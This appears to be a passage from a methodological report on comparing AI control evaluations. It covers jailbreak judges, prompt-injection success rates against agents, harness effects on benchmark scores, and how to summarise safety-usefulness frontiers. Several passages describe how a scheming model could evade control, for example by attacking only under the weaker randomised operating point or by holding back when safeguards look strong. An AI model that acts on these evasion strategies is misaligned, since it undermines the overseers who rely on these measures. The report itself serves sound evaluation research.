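The evaluations must also use the same judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared judges in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, using jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases as successes, which ranked the attack first among eight.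 A language model that also judged whether the answers were specific and convincing counted only four successes, which ranked the attack last. Many of the responses had just translated the request back into English.

Using one judge for both results removes that difference but can leave another. Suppose attacks truly succeed at a rate s, and the judge recognises a share t of the successes and wrongly counts a share e of the failures. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be

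t·s + e·(1 − s)

In their example, attacks on two systems each actually succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge counts 76% of successful attacks (t) and 16% of failed attacks (e) as successes for one system, but 90% and 30% for the other. The two systems would appear to have safety of 0.54 and 0.40 even though they are equally safe, so evaluators need to check the judge's errors separately for each model.

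### Worst-case safety and the number of attacks

A red team usually tries several attack strategies and reports safety against the most successful one. Trying more attacks can lower this worst-case safety but never raise it.

Suppose the success rates of attacks on one control measure are spread evenly between 0 and 50%, and the red team draws attacks at random. With one attack, the expected success rate is 25%, so expected safety is 75%. With k attacks, the chance that every rate is below x is (x/0.5)^k, so the expected highest rate is 0.5 × k/(k + 1).

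| Attacks tried | Expected highest success rate | Expected worst-case safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 9 | 45% | 55% |
| 49 | 49% | 51% |

Trying nine attacks instead of one lowers expected safety by 20 percentage points, although the safeguards have not changed. True worst-case safety is 50%, so the nine-attack result is more accurate, though it looks worse. A weaker control measure, with attack success rates of up to 60%, would have an expected safety of 70% if tested with only one attack, and would seem much better than the first measure at 55% after nine. With nine attacks, the weaker measure's expected safety would be 46%.

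Readers can partly correct for this if the team publishes a success rate for every attack. Suppose nine attacks succeed at rates of 5%, 10% and so on up to 45%. The higher rate in each possible pair averages 33%, so a team that tried only two of these attacks would on average have reported 67% safety, compared with 55% for all nine. The 67% figure is the fairer one to compare with another evaluation's result based on two attacks. Readers can only adjust to a smaller number of attacks, because they can infer little from one attack's success rate about how another eight would have done. The correction also assumes that the attacks are interchangeable, which is doubtful if the red team improved its later attacks by studying the earlier ones.

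Repeated attempts at the same goal are another form of effort. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its new jailbreak and 31% for an established one. The study counted the new jailbreak as successful on a request if any of 392 responses succeeded, but allowed the established one a single response per request. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses would succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent requests without any jailbreak to a version of Llama 2. When they sampled 50 responses to each request at a setting that makes outputs more random, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak against the same model, although it used a different judge.

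Giving attacks the same number of attempts can reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites requests with DeepInception, which hides them in nested fiction. Against the model Vicuna, rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 responses and DeepInception had one. When both were limited to five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The researchers also reduced the number of parallel searches in the rewriting attack, so the limit on responses may explain only part of the reversal. They caution that attacks given the same number of responses can still use different amounts of computing, because some use additional models or long optimisation runs.

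Two comparisons may disagree even if each gives its systems equal testing effort, because one may use little effort and the other a lot. Besides testing detectors, Chen and colleagues measured how often prompt injections succeeded against AI agents on 1,024 tasks. They started with the injection on the original web page. If it failed, another model studied the agent's response and revised the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total.

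| Share of tasks on which the attack succeeded | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection only | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Calculated for 64 independent attempts at that rate | 27% | 73% |
| Up to 64 attempts with revisions | 65% | 31% |

GPT-5.5 looks safer than Sonnet 5 on the original injections but much less safe once the attacker can revise them. The formula for independent attempts, used in the middle row, puts the two models in the wrong order. Revision made attacks on GPT-5.5 far more effective than repetition alone would have, while every attempt against Sonnet 5 failed on about 70% of tasks. A result for a fixed attack is therefore a poor basis for estimating safety against an attacker who can learn from failure.

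The forbidden outcomes have to match too. With revisions, attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded on 81% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 41% for Sonnet 5. Attacks that had to change something in the application succeeded on 29% for GPT-5.5 and 8% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 is safer on both kinds of task, but comparing its 41% with GPT-5.5's 29% would suggest the opposite.

### Harness settings and GPT-6 Astra's two scores

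The harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It determines what the model sees and remembers, so it can greatly affect the model's score. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that measures how well an AI system learns unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

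The two headline scores differ in reasoning effort as well, since the 62.7% comes from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high".

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The effect of the harness ranges from 36 to 81 points in these rows, so no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into the other. ARC Prize considers both harnesses legitimate because they measure different things. The Standard harness is used to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built.

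The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness was still large, at 55 points, but smaller than the 92 points implied by the published comparison.

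OpenAI had shown in July how much the older model's score depended on its harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history instead of deleting the oldest parts. The 38.3% is still not comparable with Astra's 99.9%, because OpenAI used the benchmark's public games and ARC Prize's headline scores come from a semi-private set.

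The harness in a control evaluation could affect both usefulness and safety scores, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has no attacks and no safety score. Deleting a model's reasoning after each action would probably reduce the number of honest tasks it completes, but it could also raise safety by stopping a hostile model from following a long plan. If only one of two teams deletes reasoning this way, they might mistake the effect of this difference for an effect of their safeguards.

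### What to match, vary and report

Matching every condition makes a comparison fair for one combination of budget, models and effort, but the ranking may reverse under another, as it did for the two monitors and for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5. Evaluators can detect such reversals by varying one condition at a time.

| Condition | Match | Vary | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit budget | Share of cases and the unit (action, output or run) | Budget, across the range a developer could afford | Detection rate at each budget, with the threshold set on honest cases |
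| Reviewers | Expertise, time per case and feedback | How often an attack appears among the cases they inspect | Share of inspected attacks they miss and of honest cases they reject |
| Models | Trusted and untrusted models, including versions | One model at a time | Usefulness of the trusted model alone, with safeguards, and of the unrestricted untrusted model |
| Attacks | Forbidden outcomes, knowledge of the safeguards, number of strategies and attempts, computing | Effort, from one fixed attack to many revised ones | Success rate of every attack and the rule for stopping |
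| Judge | Same judge and success criteria | A second judge on the same saved runs | Judge's error rates for each model |
| Harness | Memory, tools and reasoning effort | A common harness and each developer's own | All settings, with the cost of each run |

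## Reducing a curve to one number

Even after two teams match their definitions, audit budgets, models and testing effort, each has a set of operating points rather than a single score. Sometimes one frontier covers the other, meaning that for every point on the second, the first has a point at least as good in both safety and usefulness. More often neither does, and anyone who wants a ranking has to reduce each frontier to one number. That number can be the safety at a fixed usefulness, the usefulness at a fixed safety, or the area under the frontier. Each depends on a choice that evaluators may not state.

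### Safety at a fixed usefulness

The evaluator picks a level of usefulness, u₀, and takes the best safety available at that level or above:

S(u₀) = highest safety among operating points with usefulness ≥ u₀

The invented control measure from earlier, here called E, has three (usefulness, safety) points on its frontier: (0.95, 0.60), (0.85, 0.80) and (0.60, 0.95). Its rival T has one point, (0.90, 0.70). At u₀ = 0.85, E scores 0.80 and T scores 0.70. At u₀ = 0.90, only E's first point is useful enough, so E scores 0.60 and T scores higher, still at 0.70.

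This summary is sound when the deployment determines u₀, for example because a developer would not use the untrusted model if it completed less than 85% of tasks. Teams can also apply it consistently, because usefulness is measured on honest runs and does not depend on the red team's skill. Without such a reason for u₀, an evaluator can favor T by choosing 0.90 or E by choosing 0.85.

E does badly at 0.90 partly because its team tested nothing between 0.85 and 0.95. The team could test another threshold or fill the gap using the two points it already has.

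### Mixing two operating points

Before each run, the team picks the first operating point with probability λ and the second otherwise. Over many honest runs, usefulness averages λu₁ + (1 − λ)u₂. Worst-case safety is at least the average of the two points' worst-case safeties, weighted the same way.

To prove this, let s₁(a) and s₂(a) be the safety of the two points against an attack a, and let m₁ and m₂ be the lowest values that any attack achieves. The attack meets the first point in a share λ of runs and the second in the rest, so

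safety of the mixture against a = λ·s₁(a) + (1 − λ)·s₂(a) ≥ λ·m₁ + (1 − λ)·m₂

The inequality holds because s₁(a) is at least m₁ and s₂(a) is at least m₂ for every attack a, including the one that works best against the mixture.

The mixture does better than the weighted average if different attacks work best against the two points. Suppose the red team has two attacks, X and Y, to use against an even mixture of E's first two points.

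| | Safety at (0.95, 0.60) | Safety at (0.85, 0.80) | Safety of the even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Attack Y | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Worst case | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The weighted average of the worst cases is 0.70, but the mixture's worst case is 0.75, because the attacker has to choose between X and Y without knowing which point it will face. If X were the best attack against both points, the mixture's safety would be 0.70.

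Either way, E now reaches a usefulness of 0.90 with a safety of at least 0.70, which is as good as T. E also has points that T cannot match, so E is the better measure, even though the two could not be ranked from the tested points alone.

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) describes the same technique for classifiers, which, like monitors, sort cases into two classes. If a classifier's performance curve sags between two thresholds, choosing between them at random gives results on the straight line above the sag. A team willing to randomise can therefore draw its frontier with sloped lines instead of steps, though a sloped line does not show how a threshold between the two would perform.

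The proof assumes that the red team has tried each attack against both points. If it tried an attack against only one, the other point's true worst case may be lower than measured. When safety is scored per run, the chosen point also has to stay the same for the whole run.

A model that can detect which point is in force may cause a more serious problem. If it has to attack on a particular run, it will use the best attack against that point, and safety will equal the weighted average. If it can wait, it will attack only under the weaker point, and safety over its attacks will fall to 0.60.

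The average can then be misleading, as an extreme mixture shows. Suppose a trusted model completes 40% of tasks, and the untrusted model without safeguards completes 80% with a safety of 0.10. A developer who randomly assigns three-quarters of tasks to the untrusted model and the rest to the trusted model gets a usefulness of 0.70 and, by the formula, a safety of 0.325. But the untrusted model can identify the tasks it has received, and none of them have safeguards. The 0.325 is correct for sabotage of one particular task, which may go to the trusted model. For a harm that the untrusted model could cause during any task, such as leaking data, safety is still 0.10.

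### Usefulness at a fixed safety

An evaluator can instead fix the safety requirement, s₀:

U(s₀) = highest usefulness among operating points with safety ≥ s₀

Reporting U(s₀), the highest usefulness achieved with safety of at least s₀, is sound when a developer has decided how much risk it will accept and wants to know how much work it can get within that limit. Even if no operating point meets the requirement, the developer can use the trusted model alone, whose safety is 1 by assumption, so U(s₀) should never be lower than the trusted model's usefulness.

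The two fixed-level summaries can give opposite rankings. Among tested points, E has higher safety at a usefulness of 0.85 (0.80 against 0.70), but T has higher usefulness at a safety of 0.70 (0.90 against 0.85). With mixing, E also reaches a usefulness of 0.90 at a safety of 0.70, so the summaries no longer disagree.

Mixing also removes sudden drops. Without it, E's usefulness is 0.85 at s₀ = 0.80 but only 0.60 at s₀ = 0.81, where (0.60, 0.95) is the only tested point that qualifies. In a test with 100 attack runs, one more successful attack could therefore lower E's usefulness by 0.25. If the team mixes the second and third points, usefulness at s₀ = 0.81 is 0.83.

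A safety requirement, s₀, is harder to reuse across reports than a level of usefulness, because a safety score depends on the counting rule and the number of attacks. The safeguards in the earlier example would probably meet a requirement of 0.70 after one attack and fail it after nine. A report that states s₀ therefore also needs to state the counting rule and the number of attacks.

### Area under the frontier

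Using the area under the curve seems to avoid having to choose a level, because the area covers all of them. Researchers in multi-objective optimisation, who search for solutions that trade several goals against one another, call this area the hypervolume indicator. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) describe it in *The Hypervolume Indicator* as one of the most widely used measures of the quality of a set of solutions.

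To calculate it, the evaluator chooses a reference point (r_u, r_s) that is worse than the results of interest. Each operating point forms a rectangle with the reference point at the opposite corner, and the indicator is the area that the rectangles cover together. For a single operating point (u, s), it is (u − r_u)(s − r_s). For a whole frontier, it is

H = ∫ max(0, S(u) − r_s) du, from u = r_u to u = 1

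where S(u) is the safety at a fixed usefulness of u, or zero if no operating point is that useful. Area is thus a sum of fixed-usefulness scores in which every level of usefulness above r_u counts equally. From the reference point (0, 0), E's area is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.83, and T's is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63.

The reference point can determine the ranking. Suppose two new control measures, P and Q, have one operating point each, P at (0.9, 0.5) and Q at (0.6, 0.8).

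| Reference point and safety scale | Area of P | Area of Q | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | Q |
| (0.3, 0) | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | P |
| (0.3, 0), with safety rescaled as −log₁₀(1 − safety) | 0.6 × 0.301 = 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.699 = 0.21 | Q |

An evaluator could defend any of these rows. Zero is the natural end of both scales. A usefulness of 0.3 is a reasonable starting point if the trusted model achieves that much alone. The logarithm in the last row gives equal credit for each tenfold cut in successful attacks, so raising safety from 0.90 to 0.99 counts as much as raising it from 0 to 0.90.

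P has the larger area when the ratio of P's usefulness to Q's exceeds the ratio of Q's safety to P's, with both measured from the reference point. From (0, 0), the usefulness ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and the safety ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so Q is slightly ahead. Raising the reference usefulness to 0.3 changes the usefulness ratio to 0.6/0.3 = 2, which puts P ahead. Putting safety on the logarithmic scale then raises the safety ratio to 0.699/0.301 = 2.3, so Q leads again. On the ordinary scale, P overtakes Q once the reference usefulness passes 0.1.

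*Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) gives an example with two larger sets of points. Lower values are better here, so the reference point lies above the sets. With the reference point at (11, 9), the first set has an area of 44 and the second has 40. With it at (10, 11), the first has 48 and the second has 49.

Results that are worse than the reference point on either axis add nothing to the area. With a reference usefulness of 0.6, Q would score zero however safe it was. Researchers often place the reference point slightly beyond the worst values on the best known frontier. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (Tang, Liang and Li, 2026) compares four search algorithms. On large problems, their results differed so much that only the best algorithm would have scored above zero with that placement. The paper therefore uses a reference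 point slightly beyond the worst values among the best of a set of randomly generated solutions.

Control evaluations already have baselines that could serve the same purpose. The reference point could combine the usefulness of the trusted model alone with the safety of the untrusted model without safeguards. A control measure would then score above zero only if at least one of its operating points was more useful than the trusted model and safer than the untrusted model without safeguards. This would make the reference point less arbitrary, but the ranking would still depend on which trusted model the team used.

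Using area is most justified when all the results come from one setting, the evaluators fixed the reference point before seeing the results, and nobody yet knows how much usefulness the deployment will need. A developer who does know should look only at the relevant part of the frontier. *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (Tanabe and Li, 2023) points out that hypervolume and two other common indicators do not account for the decision-maker's preferences. It reviews 14 indicators that do, and finds that the choice among them also affects how algorithms rank.

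### What a larger area proves

Hypervolume is consistent with dominance. If one frontier covers another and the second does not cover the first, the first has the larger area, provided that all points are better than the reference point on both axes. Guerreiro and colleagues report that only indicators based on hypervolume have this property.

A frontier with a larger area does not necessarily cover the other. *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) explains that a larger area shows only that the first frontier is not worse than the second. It may be better, or the two may be incomparable. Without mixing, E's area is 0.83 and T's is 0.63, so T does not cover E, but E may not cover T either.

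Zitzler and colleagues also proved that no finite list of scores can always determine whether one frontier is better than another, if each score is computed from one frontier alone, as area is. For any finite k, there are more possible frontiers than lists of k real numbers, so two different frontiers must share a list. One of those two is better than some third frontier that the other does not beat, but a rule that uses only the lists must give both the same result against that third frontier.

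Real control evaluations produce only a few operating points, so this theorem does not strictly apply to them. For example, if every frontier has at most four points, one number can store all the coordinates in its digits. Alternating the digits of usefulness and safety would turn P into 0.95 and Q into 0.68. A computer could recover the coordinates and check for dominance, but the order of the two numbers would be meaningless.

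A second theorem matters more here because it concerns scores in which higher means better. Suppose that one point must be at least as good as another on every score exactly when it is at least as good on every axis. Then there must be at least as many scores as axes. With only one score, for example, either P would score at least as high as Q or the reverse, although neither dominates. Even a single operating point therefore needs two numbers, and its usefulness and safety are enough.

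Comparing frontiers in pairs avoids the limit. One can calculate how much each frontier would have to gain on both axes to cover the other. With only the tested points, E would need to gain 0.05 to cover T, and T would need to gain 0.25 to cover E, so neither covers the other. With mixing, E needs no gain and T still does, so E is better. The drawback is that every new result must be compared with each old one, and the outcome may be a set of unranked pairs instead of a single ranking.

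### Testing whether a ranking survives rescaling

Usefulness and safety have no natural common unit, so a convincing ranking should not depend on how the evaluator draws the axes. Measuring safety in percent instead of fractions multiplies every area by 100, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that this kind of scaling leaves the order of areas unchanged. A logarithm can change the order, as it did for P and Q, because it stretches some parts of the axis more than others.

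The table shows which comparisons can change. It assumes that the evaluator converts any fixed level to the new scale as well.

| Comparison | Multiply one axis by a constant | Stretch one axis unevenly | Move the reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Same order | Same order | Not used |
| Safety at fixed usefulness | Same order | Same order | Not used |
| Usefulness at fixed safety | Same order | Same order | Not used |
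| Area | Same order | Order can change | Order can change |
| Dominance move | Order can change | Order can change | Not used |

The last row shows the measure that Li and Yao propose as an alternative to area. It is the smallest total distance that a set's points must move before the set covers another set. It needs no reference point, and they present it as needing no extra parameters. However, it adds distances along different axes, so it treats a gain of 0.1 in safety as equal to a gain of 0.1 in usefulness. P needs to gain 0.3 in safety to cover Q, and Q needs to gain 0.3 in usefulness to cover P, so they tie. On the logarithmic safety scale, P would need to gain 0.40 and Q would still need to gain 0.3, so Q would be ahead.

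An evaluator who ranks control measures by area can calculate the ranking on both an ordinary and a logarithmic safety scale, starting the area at both zero usefulness and the trusted model's usefulness. If the order changes, the data do not determine which control measure is better, and the evaluator has to justify one scale by the needs of the deployment. If the order stays the same, the ranking is more credible, but some other scale might still reverse it. Such a scale always exists when the comparison is between two single points and neither dominates the other. Stretching the usefulness axis enough between 0.6 and 0.9 would make P's area larger than Q's on any safety scale, and compressing that interval enough would make Q's larger.

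Anyone who uses mixtures has to calculate them before rescaling the safety axis. An even mixture of points with safeties of 0.80 and 0.98 has a safety of at least 0.89. On a logarithmic axis, the midpoint of a straight line between them corresponds to 0.94, which the proof does not guarantee.

### The dispute over the area under the ROC curve

Statisticians have argued at length about a similar measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a monitor, this curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest case.

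Hand gives a formula that links this area to audit budgets. Suppose reviewers inspect a fixed share of all cases, and every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With a base rate of a, the average detection rate is

a/2 + (1 − a) × area

When attacks are rare, the area under the curve is roughly a monitor's average detection rate over every possible audit budget, and half of those budgets are above 50%.

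That matters whenever two curves cross, and crossing is common. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, in which one classifier was best at every threshold on only one dataset. He also makes a deeper objection, which concerns the costs of the two kinds of error. Let c be the cost of a false alarm and 1 − c the cost of a missed attack, on a scale where the two add up to 1. With a detection rate of d and a false alarm rate of f, the average loss per case is

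c(1 − a)f + (1 − c)a(1 − d)

For each value of c, the team can choose the threshold with the lowest loss. Nobody knows c exactly, so an evaluator can average these lowest losses over a range of values, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Hand proves that comparing areas amounts to comparing such averages, but with weights that come from each monitor's own distribution of scores. If L is the average loss under those weights, then

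area = 1 − L / (2a(1 − a))

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) show in *Notes on the H‐measure of classifier performance* that if each suspicion score estimates the probability that the case is an attack, the best threshold is c. A monitor whose scores cluster around 0.3 is therefore judged mainly on deployments where c is about 0.3, meaning a missed attack is a little over twice as harmful as a false alarm. One whose scores cluster around 0.01 is judged mainly on deployments where a missed attack is 99 times as harmful. But the harm from a missed attack depends on the deployment, not on which monitor missed it. Hand says this kind of evaluation is like measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

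Hand's replacement, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. It equals 1 − L/L_max, where L is now the average loss under the shared weights and L_max is the loss of a classifier that cannot separate the two classes at all. Hand advises researchers to set the weights from their knowledge of the problem, and offers a default for those who cannot. The 2009 default gave the most weight to treating both kinds of error as equally bad. The version that Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend gives the most weight to c equal to the base rate. If 1% of cases are attacks, this means treating a missed attack as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

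Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result depends on the assumption that users always choose the best threshold. They consider this too optimistic, because the best threshold on test data may not be the best one in use. They instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case and treat all values of c as equally likely. The expected loss is then

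2a(1 − a)(1 − area) + (a² + (1 − a)²)/2

This falls linearly as the area rises, and the line is the same for every classifier with the same base rate, so the inconsistency disappears. Flach and colleagues also show that H is a variant of an older measure, the area under a curve that plots lowest loss against relative cost. They consider Hand's default weights at least as arbitrary as equal weights.

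In the 2021 paper, Hand and Anagnostopoulos state the objection more narrowly. They say the area is unreasonable for comparing classifiers if users choose thresholds to minimise loss, but they accept it as a measure of how well the scores separate the two classes. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how people set thresholds. In a control evaluation, the blue team sets them deliberately, usually to fit an audit budget. The defence by Flach and colleagues relies on random thresholds, so it gives little reason to rank monitors by area. If the budget is known, the relevant number is the detection rate at that budget.

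If the budget is known only roughly, evaluators can use a partial area, which covers a limited range of false alarm rates. For the two monitors with crossing curves, M has the larger full area (0.92 against 0.86), but N has the higher average detection rate over false alarm rates up to 5% (57% against 48%). A partial area still weights every rate in its range equally, and evaluators have to choose where the range ends.

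Hand's objection also applies to the area under a safety–usefulness frontier, which weights every level of usefulness equally for every control measure. But the slope of the frontier determines how much a developer must care about safety before a given level becomes the best choice. Along the line between E's first two points, giving up 0.10 of usefulness gains 0.20 of safety. On a flatter frontier, the same sacrifice might gain only 0.02, and only a much more cautious developer would make it. Equal weights therefore imply different assumptions about how much developers care about safety for different frontiers. Scores that use one fixed exchange rate between safety and usefulness for all frontiers avoid this problem.

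### One setting or several

Within one setting, a fixed level means the same thing for every control measure, and the same reference point applies to all of them. A team improving its own safeguards can track the area from month to month, as long as the reference point, models and attacks stay the same.

The highest attainable score also differs across settings. Tang and colleagues studied algorithms that search for good tours of 100 or 500 cities, and set a separate reference point for each problem. With the same search budget, the areas for 500 cities were about 12 to 14 times as large as those for 100 because of the size of the problem, not better searching.

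The same thing happens on a smaller scale in control evaluations. In the earlier example, usefulness with safeguards exceeded the trusted model's by 0.30 out of a possible 0.40 in software repair, and by 0.06 out of a possible 0.10 in report writing. Suppose safety with safeguards is 0.90 in both settings, and the reference point has the trusted model's usefulness and zero safety.

| Setting | Area | Largest possible area | Share of the largest |
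|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 | 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 | 68% |
| Report writing | 0.06 × 0.90 = 0.054 | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 54% |

The first area is five times the second, mostly because the trusted model leaves more room for improvement in software repair. Dividing each area by its largest possible value removes that effect and brings the two results much closer.

The shares are still not on a common scale, because perfect safety at full usefulness may be impossible. Some attacks may look exactly like honest work to any monitor, and they may be more common in one setting than in the other. If the best achievable share were 70% in software repair and 95% in report writing, the safeguards in software repair would be almost as good as possible, while those in report writing could still improve a lot. Evaluators don't know these maximums. They could divide by the best area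 anyone has achieved so far, but then old scores would fall whenever someone set a record. An area of 0.27 would score 0.90 while the record was 0.30, and 0.75 once another team reached 0.36.

Another difficulty with the H measure is that it depends on the base rate of attacks. A monitor with the same detection and false alarm rates in two settings can have different H scores if attacks are more common in one. Hand considers this dependence necessary in a measure of loss, while Flach and colleagues show that a similar measure can avoid it.

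Fixed usefulness levels also need to be rescaled for each setting. If the unrestricted model completes only 80% of tasks, a usefulness of 0.85 can't be reached unless the safeguards also correct the model's mistakes. Evaluators could instead set the level at a rescaled usefulness of 0.75, which is a raw usefulness of 0.70 in software repair and 0.775 in report writing. This makes the usefulness requirements comparable, but not the safety scores, because attacks in one setting may be harder to carry out or easier to spot.

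## Putting safety and usefulness in common units

The area under a frontier trades safety against usefulness at a rate that nobody chose. A developer can instead estimate what the work is worth and how much harm an attack would do, and put both in the same unit, such as dollars. Over some fixed period,

net value = V × usefulness − q × H × (1 − safety)

V is the value of the work if the model completed every task, q is the chance that the model attacks, and H is the harm if an attack succeeds. Since 1 − safety is the chance that an attack gets past the safeguards, the subtracted term is the expected harm.

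The safety score has to count completed harms and use the same unit as q, so if q is a monthly chance of attack, the score must be per month, not per attempt. A developer can also subtract the cost of monitoring and review.

### Where the better choice flips

The ranking of control measures P (usefulness 0.9, safety 0.5) and Q (usefulness 0.6, safety 0.8) reversed when the reference point for the area moved. Their net values are 0.9V − 0.5qH and 0.6V − 0.2qH, so P's net value exceeds Q's by 0.3 × (V − qH). P is better when the ratio k = qH/V is below 1, and Q is better when it is above 1. The ratio k is the number of points of usefulness that one point of safety is worth.

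Suppose a developer uses the model in two settings. In each, the work is worth up to $100,000 a month and the chance of an attack is 1% a month. A successful attack would do $2.5 million of harm in the first setting and $12.5 million in the second. The trusted model alone has a usefulness of 0.3 and, by assumption, a safety of 1.

| | Documentation | Server administration |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a successful attack (H) | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |
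| k = qH/V | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Net value of P | $77,500 | $27,500 |
| Net value of Q | $55,000 | $35,000 |
| Net value of the trusted model alone | $30,000 | $30,000 |

P is the better choice for documentation and Q for server administration, even though each measure scores the same in both settings. A single ranking would be wrong for one of the settings. So when two evaluations disagree about which measure is better, the cause may be a real difference in stakes.

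Besides P and Q, the table includes the option of using the trusted model alone. That option is worth more than Q once k passes 1.5, so Q is the best of the three only when k is between 1 and 1.5.

For a control measure with several operating points, k determines which one to use. E's best point is (0.95, 0.60) when k is below 0.5, (0.85, 0.80) when k is between 0.5 and 1.67, and (0.60, 0.95) when k is above 1.67. The other measure, T, at (0.90, 0.70), ties with E when k is 0.5 and scores lower at every other value. This agrees with the earlier result that mixing E's operating points can match T.

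The formula uses the same q for every control measure. A hostile model that notices strong safeguards might hold back, which would lower q. If Q's safeguards halved the chance of an attack, Q would overtake P at a k of 0.75 instead of 1, with k still based on the chance of an attack under P.

### Redwood Research's tradeoff model

Developers and people worried about AI risk may not agree on k. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that did much of the early work on AI control, examines when it makes sense to think in terms of an exchange rate. In its model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and uses this "safety budget" on whatever reduces risk most per unit of usefulness lost. Anyone who wants more safety can develop better techniques, which push the frontier outward, or persuade the developer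 to increase the budget.

The model fits best when the developer shares the advocate's values and beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because it thinks a competitor one year behind would be dangerous if it took the lead. In one of several definitions the essay gives for this case, safety is the chance that the developer's own AI doesn't cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness is the chance that other people don't cause one.

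On those definitions, the two axes can be added. If the developer's AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and other people have a 10% chance, the total risk is at most 12% (11.8% if the two are independent), so one point of safety is worth almost exactly one point of usefulness. Even a very cautious developer should reject a safeguard that cuts its own risk from 2% to 1% but causes enough delay to raise the other risk from 10% to 12%, because a catastrophe would become more likely overall.

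Control evaluations don't report usefulness in this form. To convert their results, a developer would have to estimate how much completing another 10% of tasks reduces the chance that someone else causes a catastrophe. The same difficulty arises if usefulness is the developer's speed of progress, another of the essay's definitions. A safeguard might reduce usefulness as much as a 20% slowdown would, but weighing that against safety requires a model of how speed affects risk.

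The definitions that Redwood Research has used in its control research come closest to the net-value formula. Safety is the expected value of using the model if it is scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own), and usefulness is the expected value if it is not. If q is the chance that the model is scheming, and a scheming model always attacks, the combined expected value is

(1 − q) × V × usefulness − q × H × (1 − safety)

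The only change is that a scheming model's work no longer counts. That raises k by 1% when q is 1% and doubles it when q is 50%.

Suppose a safety advocate in the server administration example puts the chance of an attack at 1% a month and prefers Q, while the developer puts it at 0.2%, which gives a k of 0.25, and prefers P. Switching to Q would cost $22,500 a month by the developer's estimate and gain $7,500 a month by the advocate's. Evidence about q could settle this dispute, but not one in which they agreed on q and the developer left harm to outsiders out of H.

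An advocate with some leverage can still bargain. Redwood Research gives the example of employees who could threaten to quit. The developer might agree to changes up to a fixed total cost and let the employees choose them. The employees would then pick the changes that add the most safety for that cost. Here too, the safety–usefulness trade-off is a good guide to what the developer will do.

According to the essay, the model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The company then does whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost. Whether it adopts a safeguard may depend more on how easily outsiders can understand and verify it than on how much safety it adds. The essay describes these cases as plausibly more important than the simple bargain.

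A legal limit on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would restore efficient trade-offs, but the author doubts that governments will set one. He expects companies to impose a risk of roughly 10% or 20% a year, and thinks governments that believed this would take far more drastic action. If a company did certify that its risk was below a legal threshold, he would expect the assessment to be wrong.

This failure limits what net value can predict, but it does not change which measure is better for given stakes. It also gives a reason to consider whether a safeguard still works when the company has little interest in making it work, which neither axis covers. This concern is one reason the author has favoured control, which he thinks outsiders can evaluate more robustly than alignment.

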